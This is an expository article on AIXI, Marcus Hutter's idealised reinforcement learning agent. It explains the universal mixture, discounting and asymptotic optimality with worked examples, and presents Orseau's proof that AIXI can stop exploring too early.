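# Why AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour, and what that means for its guarantees

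## How AIXI chooses actions and what convergence would mean

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act in an environment it does not know. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction weights every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for someone who already knows how likely each result of each action is. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers treat it as an ideal that describes what an agent with unlimited computing power would do if it began with almost no assumptions about the world.

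*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. One test of this claim is whether AIXI, after running for a very long time, does as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. If it does, its behaviour converges to the optimum. AIXI's behaviour need not converge, even though AIXI is optimal by definition in another sense.

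### Actions, percepts and environments

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, containing an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that covers most of this theory, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its rewards come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

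The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that gives the next action for every history. An environment ν gives the probability of each possible percept for every history and action. The true environment μ is the one the agent is actually in.

Most theory in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents of this kind, makes stronger assumptions than AIXI's theory does. A common assumption is that the next percept depends only on the last percept and the last action, so the agent can ignore everything earlier. Another is that the agent can always get back to where it was. AIXI's theory makes neither assumption. The whole history may matter, the agent may see only part of what is going on, and the environment may contain traps, which are parts that the agent cannot leave and where it can get less reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025)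 point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that without the usual assumptions it is hard to prove that an agent converges to anything.

### The class of environments

AIXI does not know μ, so it works with a class of candidates. Hutter chose the class of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. An environment in this class is like a program that reads the agent's actions one at a time, flips coins if necessary, and prints percepts.

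A semimeasure is like a probability measure, except that the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than 1. Suppose a program prints percept A with probability 1/2 and percept B with probability 1/4, and otherwise loops forever and prints nothing. The probabilities then add up to 3/4. AIXI cannot exclude such programs because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will keep printing forever. The missing quarter can be read as the chance that the agent dies, or as a defect in a hypothesis that has run out of predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, regard semimeasures as mainly a technical trick and say that the choice of interpretation makes no difference.

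"Lower semicomputable" means that a computer can approximate the probabilities from below. For the program above, the computer can try more and more sequences of coin flips, run each for longer and longer, and add up the probabilities of the runs that have printed A so far. This total never falls, and it approaches 1/2. But the computer has no general way to tell how far the total is from its limit, because a run that has printed nothing yet might still print A later.

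"Chronological" means that a percept may depend on the actions up to that step but not on later ones. The notation ν(e₁…eₜ ∥ a₁…aₜ) is the probability that ν produces those percepts if the agent takes those actions. The actions are inputs, so ν assigns them no probability.

The class contains every environment that a computer could simulate, with or without randomness. Theorems about AIXI generally assume that μ is in this class. Leike considers this a weak assumption, because the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and nothing suggests that the physical universe is uncomputable.

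### The universal mixture

AIXI's belief about what will happen is a weighted average over the whole class, the universal mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ∥ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ∥ a₁…aₜ)

The sum runs over every environment ν in the class. The starting weights w(ν) form the universal prior. Each weight is positive, so AIXI rules out no environment in the class in advance, and the weights add up to at most 1.

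The weights come from a reference universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The standard choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that picks out ν on that machine. If that program is ten bits long, the environment gets a weight of about one in a thousand. If it is thirty bits long, the weight is about one in a billion. The mixture can also be defined by running the machine on a program of random bits, with the agent's actions as input, and taking the probability that it prints the given percepts. Leike and Hutter note that the two constructions are equivalent, though the numbers need not be equal.

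Either way, the weights depend on the machine, since a description that is short on one may be long on another. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by at most a constant. No such bound holds for AIXI, and a badly chosen machine can do lasting damage to its performance.

As percepts come in, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If h is the history so far, then

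w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

where ν(h) is short for the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h, given the actions in h. An environment gains weight when it gave the percepts a higher probability than the mixture did.

A toy case with two environments shows the arithmetic. The agent has two levers. The steady lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in the rich environment and 0.1 in the poor one, and otherwise gives 0. The starting weights are 0.4 for rich and 0.6 for poor, so the mixture assigns probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 to a reward of 1 from the risky lever. If the agent pulls that lever and gets 1, the weight of the rich environment rises to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. If it gets 0, the weight falls to 0.04/0.58, or about 0.07.

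If the agent pulls the steady lever instead, it gets 1/2. That reward is certain in both environments, so the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent learns nothing about the other lever however often it pulls the steady one.

### Value, discount and effective horizon

To rank policies one needs a single number for a stream of future rewards. A discount function supplies a weight γₜ ≥ 0 for the reward at each step t, with a finite total, so that an endless stream has a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the weight still to come, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …, and hₜ for the history before step t. The value of policy π in environment ν is then

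V(π, ν, hₜ) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

where E is the expectation when π acts in ν from hₜ onward. If a program in the class stops printing percepts, no further reward comes, so missing probability counts the same as a reward of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the effect with an environment that has a cautious action and a greedy one. The greedy action gives twice the reward, but each time it is taken, there is a 1/2 chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. If the rewards are scaled to 1/2 and 1 and each step is weighted half as much as the one before, the always-cautious policy has value 1/2 and the always-greedy policy has value 1/3.

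Convergence is meaningful only if values are divided by Γₜ. With the usual geometric discount, for example γₜ = 0.9ᵗ, the weight still to come shrinks from 9 at step 1 to less than 0.0003 by step 100. Without the division, the difference in value between the best and worst policies would vanish too, and every agent would seem to converge. Dividing by Γₜ keeps values between 0 and 1 at every step, so a gap of 0.3 matters as much at step one million as at step one.

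The discount also affects how far ahead an agent effectively looks. The effective horizon Hₜ(ε) is the number of steps from t that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. With a geometric discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.05, it is 29 steps at every t. With some discounts it grows. For γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)) and the same ε, it is 19t, or 1,900 steps at step 100 and 19,000 at step 1,000. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) allow for growing horizons partly because humans generally become less short-sighted as they get older. If two policies agree over the whole effective horizon, their values differ by at most ε. An agent may therefore have to follow an unfamiliar course of action for about that long to find out what it is worth.

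### How AIXI picks an action

AIXI is the policy with the highest value under the mixture, that is, the π that maximises V(π, ξ, h) for every history h. Written out up to some last step m, its choice at step t is the action aₜ that attains the outermost maximum in

max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | hₜ, aₜ…aₘ)

and for an infinite future one lets m grow without limit. Each maximum stands for a choice AIXI will make, and each sum averages over percepts it cannot choose. The name for this alternation is expectimax. One works it out from the far end: find the best last action for every possible history, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present.

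The two levers illustrate this over two pulls of equal weight. If the agent pulls the steady lever first, it gets 0.5 and learns nothing, so the best it can expect from the second pull is 0.5 again. If it pulls the risky lever first, it expects only 0.42 from that pull, but it can use the result to choose its next one. After a 1, the risky lever has an expected reward of 0.79, so the agent pulls it again. After a 0, the agent switches to the steady lever. The expected reward from the second pull is therefore 0.42 × 0.79 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.62. The table also shows a second case, in which the rich environment starts with a weight of 0.3.

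| Starting weight of the rich environment | First pull | Expected reward, first pull | Expected reward, second pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | steady | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | risky | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | steady | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | risky | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

With a weight of 0.4, the agent gives up some reward now for information it can use later. AIXI therefore does explore when the reward it expects to gain under ξ exceeds the reward it expects to give up. With a weight of 0.3 and two pulls, the expected gain is too small, so it does not explore. The horizon also matters. With the same weight of 0.3 but three pulls left, the risky lever has a slightly higher expected reward, 1.51 compared with 1.50.

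The definition of AIXI describes a family of policies. Two actions can tie for the highest value, in which case the agent may take either, and each choice of reference machine gives a different ξ.

### Three things that could converge

In the case with a weight of 0.3 and two pulls, suppose that the true environment is the rich one. The agent pulls the steady lever twice. It correctly predicts a reward of 1/2 each time and correctly puts the value of its own policy at 0.5. A policy that pulls the risky lever both times would have a value of 0.9, so the agent falls short by 0.4 even though nothing it sees contradicts its beliefs.

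Predictions converge when the probabilities that ξ gives to coming percepts approach those of μ along the history the agent actually produces. The estimated value of the agent's own policy converges when V(π, ξ, hₜ) approaches V(π, μ, hₜ). AIXI has this property, which is called on-policy convergence. The gap to the optimum is the difference between the policy's true value, V(π, μ, hₜ), and V∗(μ, hₜ), the highest value that any policy could reach in μ from the same history. An agent with full knowledge of μ would achieve this highest value if it took over at step t. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call this informed agent AIMU.

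Lattimore and Hutter gave two precise versions of the demand that the gap should close. A policy π has strong asymptotic optimality if, for every environment μ in the class,

V∗(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

where h₁, h₂, … are the histories that π itself produces in μ. In a random environment this has to happen with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality asks only that the average of the gap go to zero:

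(1/n) · Σ [V∗(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ)] → 0 as n → ∞, with the sum over t = 1, …, n

A policy that meets the strong condition also meets the weak one. The converse fails, as a short reward sequence shows. Let one action always pay 1 and another always pay 0, and let a policy take the good action except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its rewards are

0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …

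Suppose each step weighs half as much as the one before, so that the next reward carries half the value. The best possible value is always 1. Just before each lapse, the policy's value is a little below 1/2, so the gap jumps back above 1/2 at every power of two, including steps 16 and 1,024. The gap therefore never settles at zero, and the policy fails the strong condition. But its average gap shrinks towards zero, from about 0.26 over the first 16 steps to 0.01 over the first 1,024 and 0.00002 over the first million or so, so the policy passes the weak condition. A policy whose value stayed at 1/2 forever when 1 was possible would fail both conditions, because its gap and its average gap would stay at 1/2.

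Because the weak condition uses an average, it allows an agent to explore forever at a falling rate, whereas a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, according to Lattimore and Hutter. They believe an agent needs some such allowance for errors to learn the true environment at all.

Both conditions are easier to meet than they sound, because they compare the agent with the best possible performance from its current situation, not from the beginning. If its first action leads to a state where every reward is 0 for ever, the optimal value from step 2 on is also 0, so the gap is 0 and the agent counts as asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable for any learner in a world with traps. The conditions also set no deadline, so an agent could satisfy them and still do badly for any finite length of time.

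### What Bayes-optimality leaves open

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher value under AIXI's own mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that this holds by definition. The Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence, averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI maximises this same average, so it also has the top score by definition, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound of the measure.

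An average over environments is not the reward in any one of them. The value of a policy under ξ is the sum of its values in the separate environments, each multiplied by its current weight. Since AIXI does at least as well under ξ as the policy that would be best in μ, and since no value is negative,

V(AIXI, ξ, h) ≥ w(μ | h) · V∗(μ, h)

This bound is valid but can be very low. If μ has a current weight of one in a billion, the value AIXI expects is at least a billionth of the best attainable in μ. The bound rises only as μ gains weight, which happens only when the agent takes an action whose results differ between the candidate environments. In the steady lever example, the agent never took such an action.

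Hutter at first conjectured that AIXI was asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that he conjectured the weak form, in the class of all computable environments, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a conjecture of the strong form. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that even the weak form is false. This leaves open how much reward an agent is guaranteed in its actual environment if it is optimal by its own beliefs.

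## What AIXI does learn, and where it becomes optimal

AIXI learns to predict very well. The theorems that establish this come from a setting without actions, and most still hold when an agent chooses what to do. But AIXI's predictions can improve only where it has data, and its actions determine which data it gets.

### Prediction without actions

Solomonoff's theory is about an observer who watches a sequence of bits and cannot influence it. The source μ that produces the bits may be deterministic, like a program that prints the binary digits of π, or random, like a biased coin. The observer does not know μ and uses the action-free version of the universal mixture ξ, in which each candidate source ν has a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)).

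The deterministic case is the easiest. Suppose the shortest program for the source is 100 bits long, and the observer always predicts the bit to which ξ gives the higher probability. If the prediction is wrong, ξ gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability ξ gives the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability cannot drop below 2^(−100), because the true source alone contributes that much. The observer therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence continues. Leike gives this argument for any deterministic source with a positive weight in the mixture.

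With a random source, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes. It gets half the tosses of a fair coin wrong, for example. The fair question is how many more mistakes the observer makes than this informed predictor. Let E be the number of errors one expects from the informed predictor over some stretch of bits. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, proved that the observer's expected number of errors over the same stretch is less than

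E + H + √(2·E·H)

where H is at most K(μ) · ln 2, or about 0.69 · K(μ), plus a constant. In this version of the theorem, both predictors guess at random, choosing each bit with the probability they give it. For a source with K(μ) = 1,000 bits, and leaving out the constant, H is about 693, and the bound works out as follows.

| Errors of the informed predictor | Limit on the observer's extra errors | Extra errors as a share |
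|---|---|---|
| 0 | 693 | – |
| 10,000 | 4,400 | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 38,000 | 3.8% |
| 100,000,000 | 373,000 | 0.37% |

H is the relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) for the bits x seen so far. This ratio never exceeds 2^K(μ), since ξ includes μ with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). H is also a sum with one term for each step, and each term measures how far ξ's probabilities for the next bit are from those of μ. No term is negative and the sum stays below a fixed limit, so the terms must shrink to zero. This leads to Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which states that the expected total of the squared differences between the two probabilities is at most H/2. In the example this is about 347, so the expected number of steps at which ξ and μ differ by more than 0.1 is at most about 34,700.

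*Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives similar bounds for sequences over any finite alphabet, and similar bounds also hold for any measure of loss between 0 and 1. The square-root term comes from sources that behave almost like a fair coin, where a tiny error in ξ can make the predictor guess the less likely bit. Leike shows that the term disappears if the probabilities under μ always stay at least some distance ε from 1/2. For predictors that always choose the likelier bit, the expected number of extra errors is then at most H/ε. With ε = 0.1, this bound is about 6,930 for the source in the table, however long the sequence.

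These bounds limit the total number of errors but not when they occur. According to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, no useful bound exists for a particular time step. In one sense, convergence is extremely slow, since on a computable sequence the probability that ξ gives to the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. This happens because a hypothesis like "the pattern will break at step 10^100" has a short description, and no data can count against it until that step.

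The assumption that μ is computable also matters. For any predictor, one can build a sequence in which the next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability, so the predictor does worse than chance forever. This does not contradict the guarantee for Solomonoff's observer, because ξ is not computable and neither is the sequence built from it.

### From predictions to the value of a policy

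AIXI uses the same kind of mixture, with its actions as additional inputs. Hutter notes that the convergence proof still holds almost unchanged, because it takes the actions as given. Along the history that AIXI actually produces, the probability that ξ gives to the next percept converges to the true one. This gave Hutter hope that AIXI's actions would also converge to those of an agent that knows μ.

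Accurate predictions of each percept do not guarantee accurate values, because a value depends on the whole future and small errors can add up over a long horizon. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem about the merging of opinions that deals with this problem. Suppose that data come from a distribution P, and that an observer starts with a distribution Q that gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P. If both distributions are updated on the same data, then with probability 1 the largest difference between them over all possible events goes to zero. This includes events that no finite amount of data could settle. Leike gives the example of the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If it is true of the source, the observer's belief in it approaches 1, even though there are always more ravens to observe.

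The condition is stricter than it may look. Laplace's rule predicts the tosses of a coin of unknown bias. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. These predictions converge to the true bias. But the rule spreads probability over a continuum of possible biases, so it gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 1/2. If the coin is fair, that event has a true probability of 1, and the rule still gives it probability 0 after any number of tosses.

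AIXI avoids this problem because the true environment has a positive weight of its own. Fix a policy π. Together with μ, it gives a probability to every possible history, and together with ξ it gives another. The second is always at least w(μ) times the first, so Blackwell and Dubins' condition holds and the two distributions merge. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. If two distributions differ by at most δ on every event, the values they give differ by at most δ too. Therefore

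V(π, ξ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1 when π acts in μ. This is on-policy convergence. Hutter proved a weaker version as Theorem 5.36 of his 2005 book, in which the difference goes to zero in mean. Leike proved it with probability 1, for any discount function. If the effective horizon stays bounded, he also shows that it is enough for the beliefs about the next few steps to merge.

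The theorem holds for every policy π, but only along the histories that π produces. If π never pulls a certain lever, the event that the agent pulls it and gets a reward of 1 has probability 0 under both distributions, so they agree on this event whatever ξ implies about the lever. The theorem therefore allows some other policy to have a higher value than π in μ but a lower value in ξ, in which case the agent has no reason to switch.

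AIXI's actions can converge to the optimal ones only if its predictions also become accurate for the actions it rejects. Hutter expressed this as a condition on μ that the prediction error for every alternative action be at most a constant times the error for the action taken. He called environments that meet this condition uniform, and showed that they allow this convergence when the horizon is bounded. He also noted that some relevant environments are not uniform.

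A policy that chooses at random can meet this need by itself. If it pulls the lever with probability 1/100 at every step, the difference between the two distributions is at least a hundredth of the error about the lever, so the error goes to zero as the difference does. AIXI has no such built-in randomness.

### A worked case with two arms

A variant of the levers in the previous section shows how much reward an agent can lose while predicting everything correctly. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. With probability p, lever B always gives 0.9; otherwise it always gives 0.2. A single pull of B reveals which value it gives, so the agent only has to decide whether to try it.

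With a discount of 0.9, the next step carries a tenth of the remaining weight. If the agent tries B and it is good, the agent stays with it and the value is 0.9. If B is bad, the agent gets 0.2 once and then returns to A, for a value of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. Trying B is worthwhile if

0.9p + 0.47(1 − p) > 0.5

which means that p must exceed 0.03/0.43, or about 0.07. The 0.03 is the cost of a failed trial, and the 0.43 is the difference in value between a successful trial and a failed one.

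An agent with p = 0.05 estimates the value of trying B at 0.4915 and stays with A. It gets 0.5, as it predicted. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same beliefs, so it keeps choosing A forever. If B is good, the agent loses 0.4 at every step, even though its estimate of the value of its own policy is always exactly right. Its value stays 0.4 below the optimum, so the agent meets neither the strong nor the weak condition for asymptotic optimality.

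A more patient agent would try B. With a discount of 0.99, a failed trial loses the agent only 0.003, and the threshold for p falls to about 0.007. With a discount of 0.999, the threshold falls to about 0.0007. But for any fixed discount below 1 the threshold is positive, and an agent whose starting belief is below it never tries B, so it never learns what B would give. AIXI's reference machine determines such starting beliefs, so an unfortunate choice of machine can tie the agent to one course of action.

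The result changes if the effective horizon grows. With γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), step t carries 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight, so a failed trial loses 0.3/(t+1). An agent with p = 0.05 begins by pulling A, as before. From step 14 on, trying B immediately is better than never trying it, but the agent waits until step 27 because a failed trial loses even less later. For any positive p, however small, the agent eventually pulls B.

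### The self-optimising theorem

The growing horizon helps because of a general result. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy for a class of environments approaches the best attainable value in each of them if any single policy does. This condition is also necessary, since the Bayes-optimal policy is itself a policy.

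In more detail, let π̃ₜ be a policy that takes over at step t, after the history hₜ. There may be a different one for each t. Suppose that for every environment ν in the class

V∗(ν, hₜ) − V(π̃ₜ, ν, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1 in ν. Then the same holds for the Bayes-optimal policy in the true environment μ, provided that μ is in the class. The theorem makes no other assumption about the environments.

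The proof compares the two policies under the agent's current beliefs. Write πξ for the Bayes-optimal policy and h for the history so far. Then

w(μ | h) · [V∗(μ, h) − V(πξ, μ, h)]
≤ Σ w(ν | h) · [V∗(ν, h) − V(πξ, ν, h)]
≤ Σ w(ν | h) · [V∗(ν, h) − V(π̃ₜ, ν, h)]

The first inequality holds because the top line is one term of the sum below it, and no term in that sum is negative. The next holds because πξ has the highest average value under the current weights, and therefore the smallest average gap. By assumption, each gap in the bottom line goes to zero. A finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight, so the average gap also goes to zero.

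The remaining step is to divide by w(μ | h), the agent's belief in the true environment, which works only if that weight does not approach zero. Hutter shows that it does not by looking at the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h). When percepts come from μ, the expected next value of this ratio is never higher than its present value. Since the ratio is also never negative, it converges to a finite value with probability 1. w(μ | h) equals w(μ) divided by this ratio, so it stays above some positive level.

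The two-arm example illustrates the proof. Let π̃ₜ be the policy that pulls B at step t and then stays with the better arm. Its gap is zero if B is good, and equals the reward lost in one failed trial if B is bad. If the agent has pulled only A so far and p = 0.05, then with the growing horizon the average gap of π̃ₜ at step 1,000 is 0.95 × 0.3/1,001, or about 0.0003. Dividing by 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 0.006 on the agent's own gap if B is good. An agent that planned to pull A forever would have a gap of 0.4, so the Bayes-optimal agent cannot be planning that. With a discount of 0.9, the upper limit is 0.95 × 0.03/0.05 = 0.57 at every step, so the theorem does not exclude a gap of 0.4.

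This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's condition has to hold along the history that the Bayes-optimal agent produces. With a discount of 0.9, one policy does well on both arms. It pulls B at step 1 and then uses whichever arm is better, so its gap is zero from step 2 on. But the Bayes-optimal agent has only pulled A, so any policy that takes over from it at step 1,000 still has to choose between risking a failed trial and risking missing a good arm. With a fixed discount, neither risk gets smaller with time. Hutter notes that the Bayes-optimal agent's actions are hard to characterise in advance, so in practice one usually has to prove the condition for all possible histories.

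The guarantee also puts only a weak limit on how slowly the agent learns. Hutter proves a version for an agent that lives for m steps and does not discount rewards. If some policy falls short of the optimum by at most Δ(m) in total reward in every environment of the class, then the Bayes-optimal policy falls short in environment μ by at most Δ(m)/w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of about 2^(−30), so if Δ(m) is one unit of reward, the bound is about a billion units. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

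### Classes that meet the condition

Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, which satisfy the two common assumptions that AIXI's theory doesn't require. The first is that the next percept depends only on the current action and the last observation, called the state. The second is that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, so no mistake is permanent.

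To show that some policy approaches the optimum in all of these processes, Hutter describes a simple policy for a lifetime of m steps. The agent acts at random for the first k steps and counts how often each action leads from one state to another. It then follows the policy that would be optimal if these frequencies were the true probabilities. The random phase loses about k/m of the total reward. Afterwards, errors in the estimated frequencies reduce the reward by about 1/√k per step. Setting k to m^(2/3) balances the two losses, and the average loss per step shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3). For a lifetime of a million steps, this gives 10,000 random steps and a loss on the order of 0.01 from each source.

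The constants can be very large. If 20 states lie in a row and only one of two actions leads onward at each, 19 random actions get from one end to the other about once in 500,000 attempts. Hutter needed only to show that a suitable policy exists, so he did not try to make it efficient.

With discounting, the agent can start such a random phase at any step t and ignore everything earlier, so the condition holds for every history. The phase must get longer as t increases so that the estimates become exact, but its share of the remaining weight must shrink to zero. Both are possible if γₜ₊₁/γₜ approaches 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit. The discount 1/t² meets this requirement, but geometric discounting does not.

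It follows that a Bayes-optimal agent with a growing horizon approaches the optimum in every process of a countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, such as the class of all those with rational transition probabilities. Hutter lists other classes with self-optimising policies, including bandits (slot-machine problems like the one with two arms), classification tasks, repeated games and some environments the agent can only partly observe.

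Sequence prediction works even with a horizon of one step. The agent's action is its guess for the next bit, its observation is the actual bit, and its reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The guesses do not affect the sequence, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the future. Each observation also reveals the reward the other guess would have received. The agent guesses the bit to which ξ assigns the higher probability, so its expected reward at that step is lower than the informed predictor's by at most twice the error in ξ's probability. That error goes to zero. The agent with two arms failed even though its discount of 0.9 gave it an effective horizon much longer than one step, because it never observed what reward arm B would have given.

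These results concern a Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains only environments of the given kind. Hutter notes that if the class contains only sources that ignore the agent's actions, the agent is Solomonoff's predictor. AIXI uses its universal class in every environment, so even when it is predicting a sequence, it also considers environments in which its guesses change what comes later. Hutter gives a bound on the order of 2^K(μ) errors for AIXI in prediction tasks. For a source with K(μ) = 20 bits, the bound is about a million errors, compared with about 20 for Solomonoff's predictor.

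No agent can have a much better bound that depends on K(μ) alone. Hutter shows this with a class of environments in which one action out of N always pays 1 and all others always pay 0. With about a million actions, it takes roughly 20 bits to specify the right one. Each failure rules out only the action just taken, so whatever order an agent tries them in, the right action comes last in some environment in the class. The agent then makes N − 1 errors, close to 2^20. A wrong prediction, by contrast, halves the probability that the mixture gives to the data.

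Hutter suggests how such a weak bound could still be useful. In the bound on later errors, the exponent is the number of bits needed to specify μ given everything the agent has already perceived. If the early percepts contain most of this information, perhaps because a teacher supplies it, the exponent becomes small and so does the bound.

### Two mirrored environments

AIXI's class of environments does not meet the condition of the self-optimising theorem. Hutter shows this with two environments, each with the actions 0 and 1, in which the first action fixes the reward from then on. In μ₀, action 0 gives a reward of 1 forever and action 1 gives a reward of 0 forever. In μ₁, the rewards are swapped.

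The agent has seen nothing before its first action, so it must choose that action in the same way in both environments. If it takes action 0 with probability q, its expected average reward is q in μ₀ and 1 − q in μ₁. At least one of these is no more than 1/2, while an agent that knew its environment would get 1 in either. A longer lifetime does not help, because the first action determines all later rewards. No policy can therefore approach the optimal average reward in both environments. Short programs can simulate both environments, so both belong to the class of all computable environments, and no policy is self-optimising in that class.

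This argument depends on measuring reward from the first step, because the gap is zero in both environments from step 2 onward. A small change extends it to later steps. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the situation unchanged, while action B, whenever the agent first takes it, leads to a reward of 1 forever in one environment and 0 forever in the other. An agent that has taken only A cannot tell which environment it is in, however long it has done so.

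If the agent continues with A forever, it falls short by 1/2 in the environment where B is good. If it takes B at once, it falls short by 1/2 where B is bad. Delaying B or choosing at random only divides this loss between the two environments. The two gaps always add up to 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4 at every step, with any discount. A growing horizon solved the two-arm problem by making the loss from a failed trial ever smaller, but it doesn't help here because the loss lasts for the agent's entire future.

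Hutter argues that one cannot blame AIXI for failing at a task that no policy could solve. This defence is fair when the agent has to guess about a trap. It does not apply to the two arms with a discount of 0.9, because a policy that pulls B once loses at most 0.3 units of reward on that step and has the best attainable value from then on, whichever kind of arm B is.

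## Environments in which AIXI stops exploring too soon

The agent choosing between two arms never tried the better one because its starting belief in it was too low. A different prior or a growing horizon would have made it pull that arm, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that neither change is enough in general. Whatever positive weights a Bayes-optimal agent gives to the computable environments, and however far ahead it plans, there is a computable environment in which it stops exploring and gets only half the reward it could get.

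### Orseau's corridor

For some environment ν and some step t₀, with probability 1, the gap to the optimum is 1/2 at every step from t₀ on. The average gap therefore also approaches 1/2, so AIXI fails both the weak and the strong conditions.

One short version of the proof uses two environments. In the first, μ, the agent stands at a junction and can stay or explore. Staying gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent at the junction. Exploring sends it down a corridor where every reward is 0, then back to the junction. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor's length is the effective horizon Hₜ(1/t), so the corridor takes up all but 1/t of the agent's remaining discount weight. With a geometric discount of 0.9, the corridor is 44 steps long if the agent enters at step 100 and 88 if it enters at step 10,000.

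Suppose AIXI explores infinitely often in μ. Whenever it enters the corridor at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, because nearly all the remaining weight falls on rewards of 0. By on-policy convergence, AIXI would therefore have to enter the corridor on late visits while expecting almost no reward.

The environment μ is deterministic and consistent with every percept so far, so its weight never falls below its starting weight w(μ). At the junction, the best policy for μ has value 1/2 in μ. AIXI could follow that policy, so its own value estimate there is at least w(μ)/2. If w(μ) is 0.001, for example, the estimate is always at least 0.0005, while the true value of entering the corridor at step 10,000 is at most 0.0001. On-policy convergence allows such a gap between the estimate and the true value only finitely many times, so after some step AIXI never enters the corridor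 again.

The second environment, ν, is identical to μ until a step t₀ after AIXI's last visit to the corridor. From then on, exploring gives a reward of 1 every time. AIXI never explores after t₀, so it sees the same percepts in ν as in μ and acts in the same way. It gets 1/2 forever when it could get 1 by exploring.

The argument assumes that the discount function is computable, because the environment must use it to compute the corridor's length. Lattimore and Hutter note that all the well-known discount functions meet this condition, but mention an exception that Hutter once suggested, in which step t has weight 2^(−K(t)). The remaining discount weight must also never reach zero, since an agent that values rewards from only finitely many steps has no long-run behaviour to judge. The horizon may stay fixed or grow. If it grows, the corridor grows with it, so the reward lost by exploring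 never becomes negligible.

### What the agent believes when it stops

A small class of environments shows how the agent's beliefs develop. It contains μ and the environments ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, where νₖ begins to reward exploration at step k. The starting weight is 1/2 for μ and 1/(2k(k+1)) for νₖ, which gives 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on. The νₖ weights add up to 1/2, so the agent initially believes there is an even chance that exploration will begin to be rewarded at some point.

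Suppose the agent enters the corridor at step 10 and finds only zeros. This rules out ν₁ to ν₁₀. The environments with a later change have a total weight of 1/22, compared with 1/2 for μ, so the agent now gives a probability of 1/12 to a later change. With a discount of 0.9, it returns to the junction at step 32.

From here on, staying gives 1/2 in every environment that is still possible, so the weights do not change while the agent stays. If it entered the corridor again later, it could get at most 1 if the change had come and at most 1/32 if it had not. The expected value of entering is therefore at most 1/12 + 11/12 × 1/32, or about 0.11, while staying is worth at least 0.5, so the agent never explores again. If the true environment is ν₁₀₀₀, it loses half the attainable reward from step 1,000 on.

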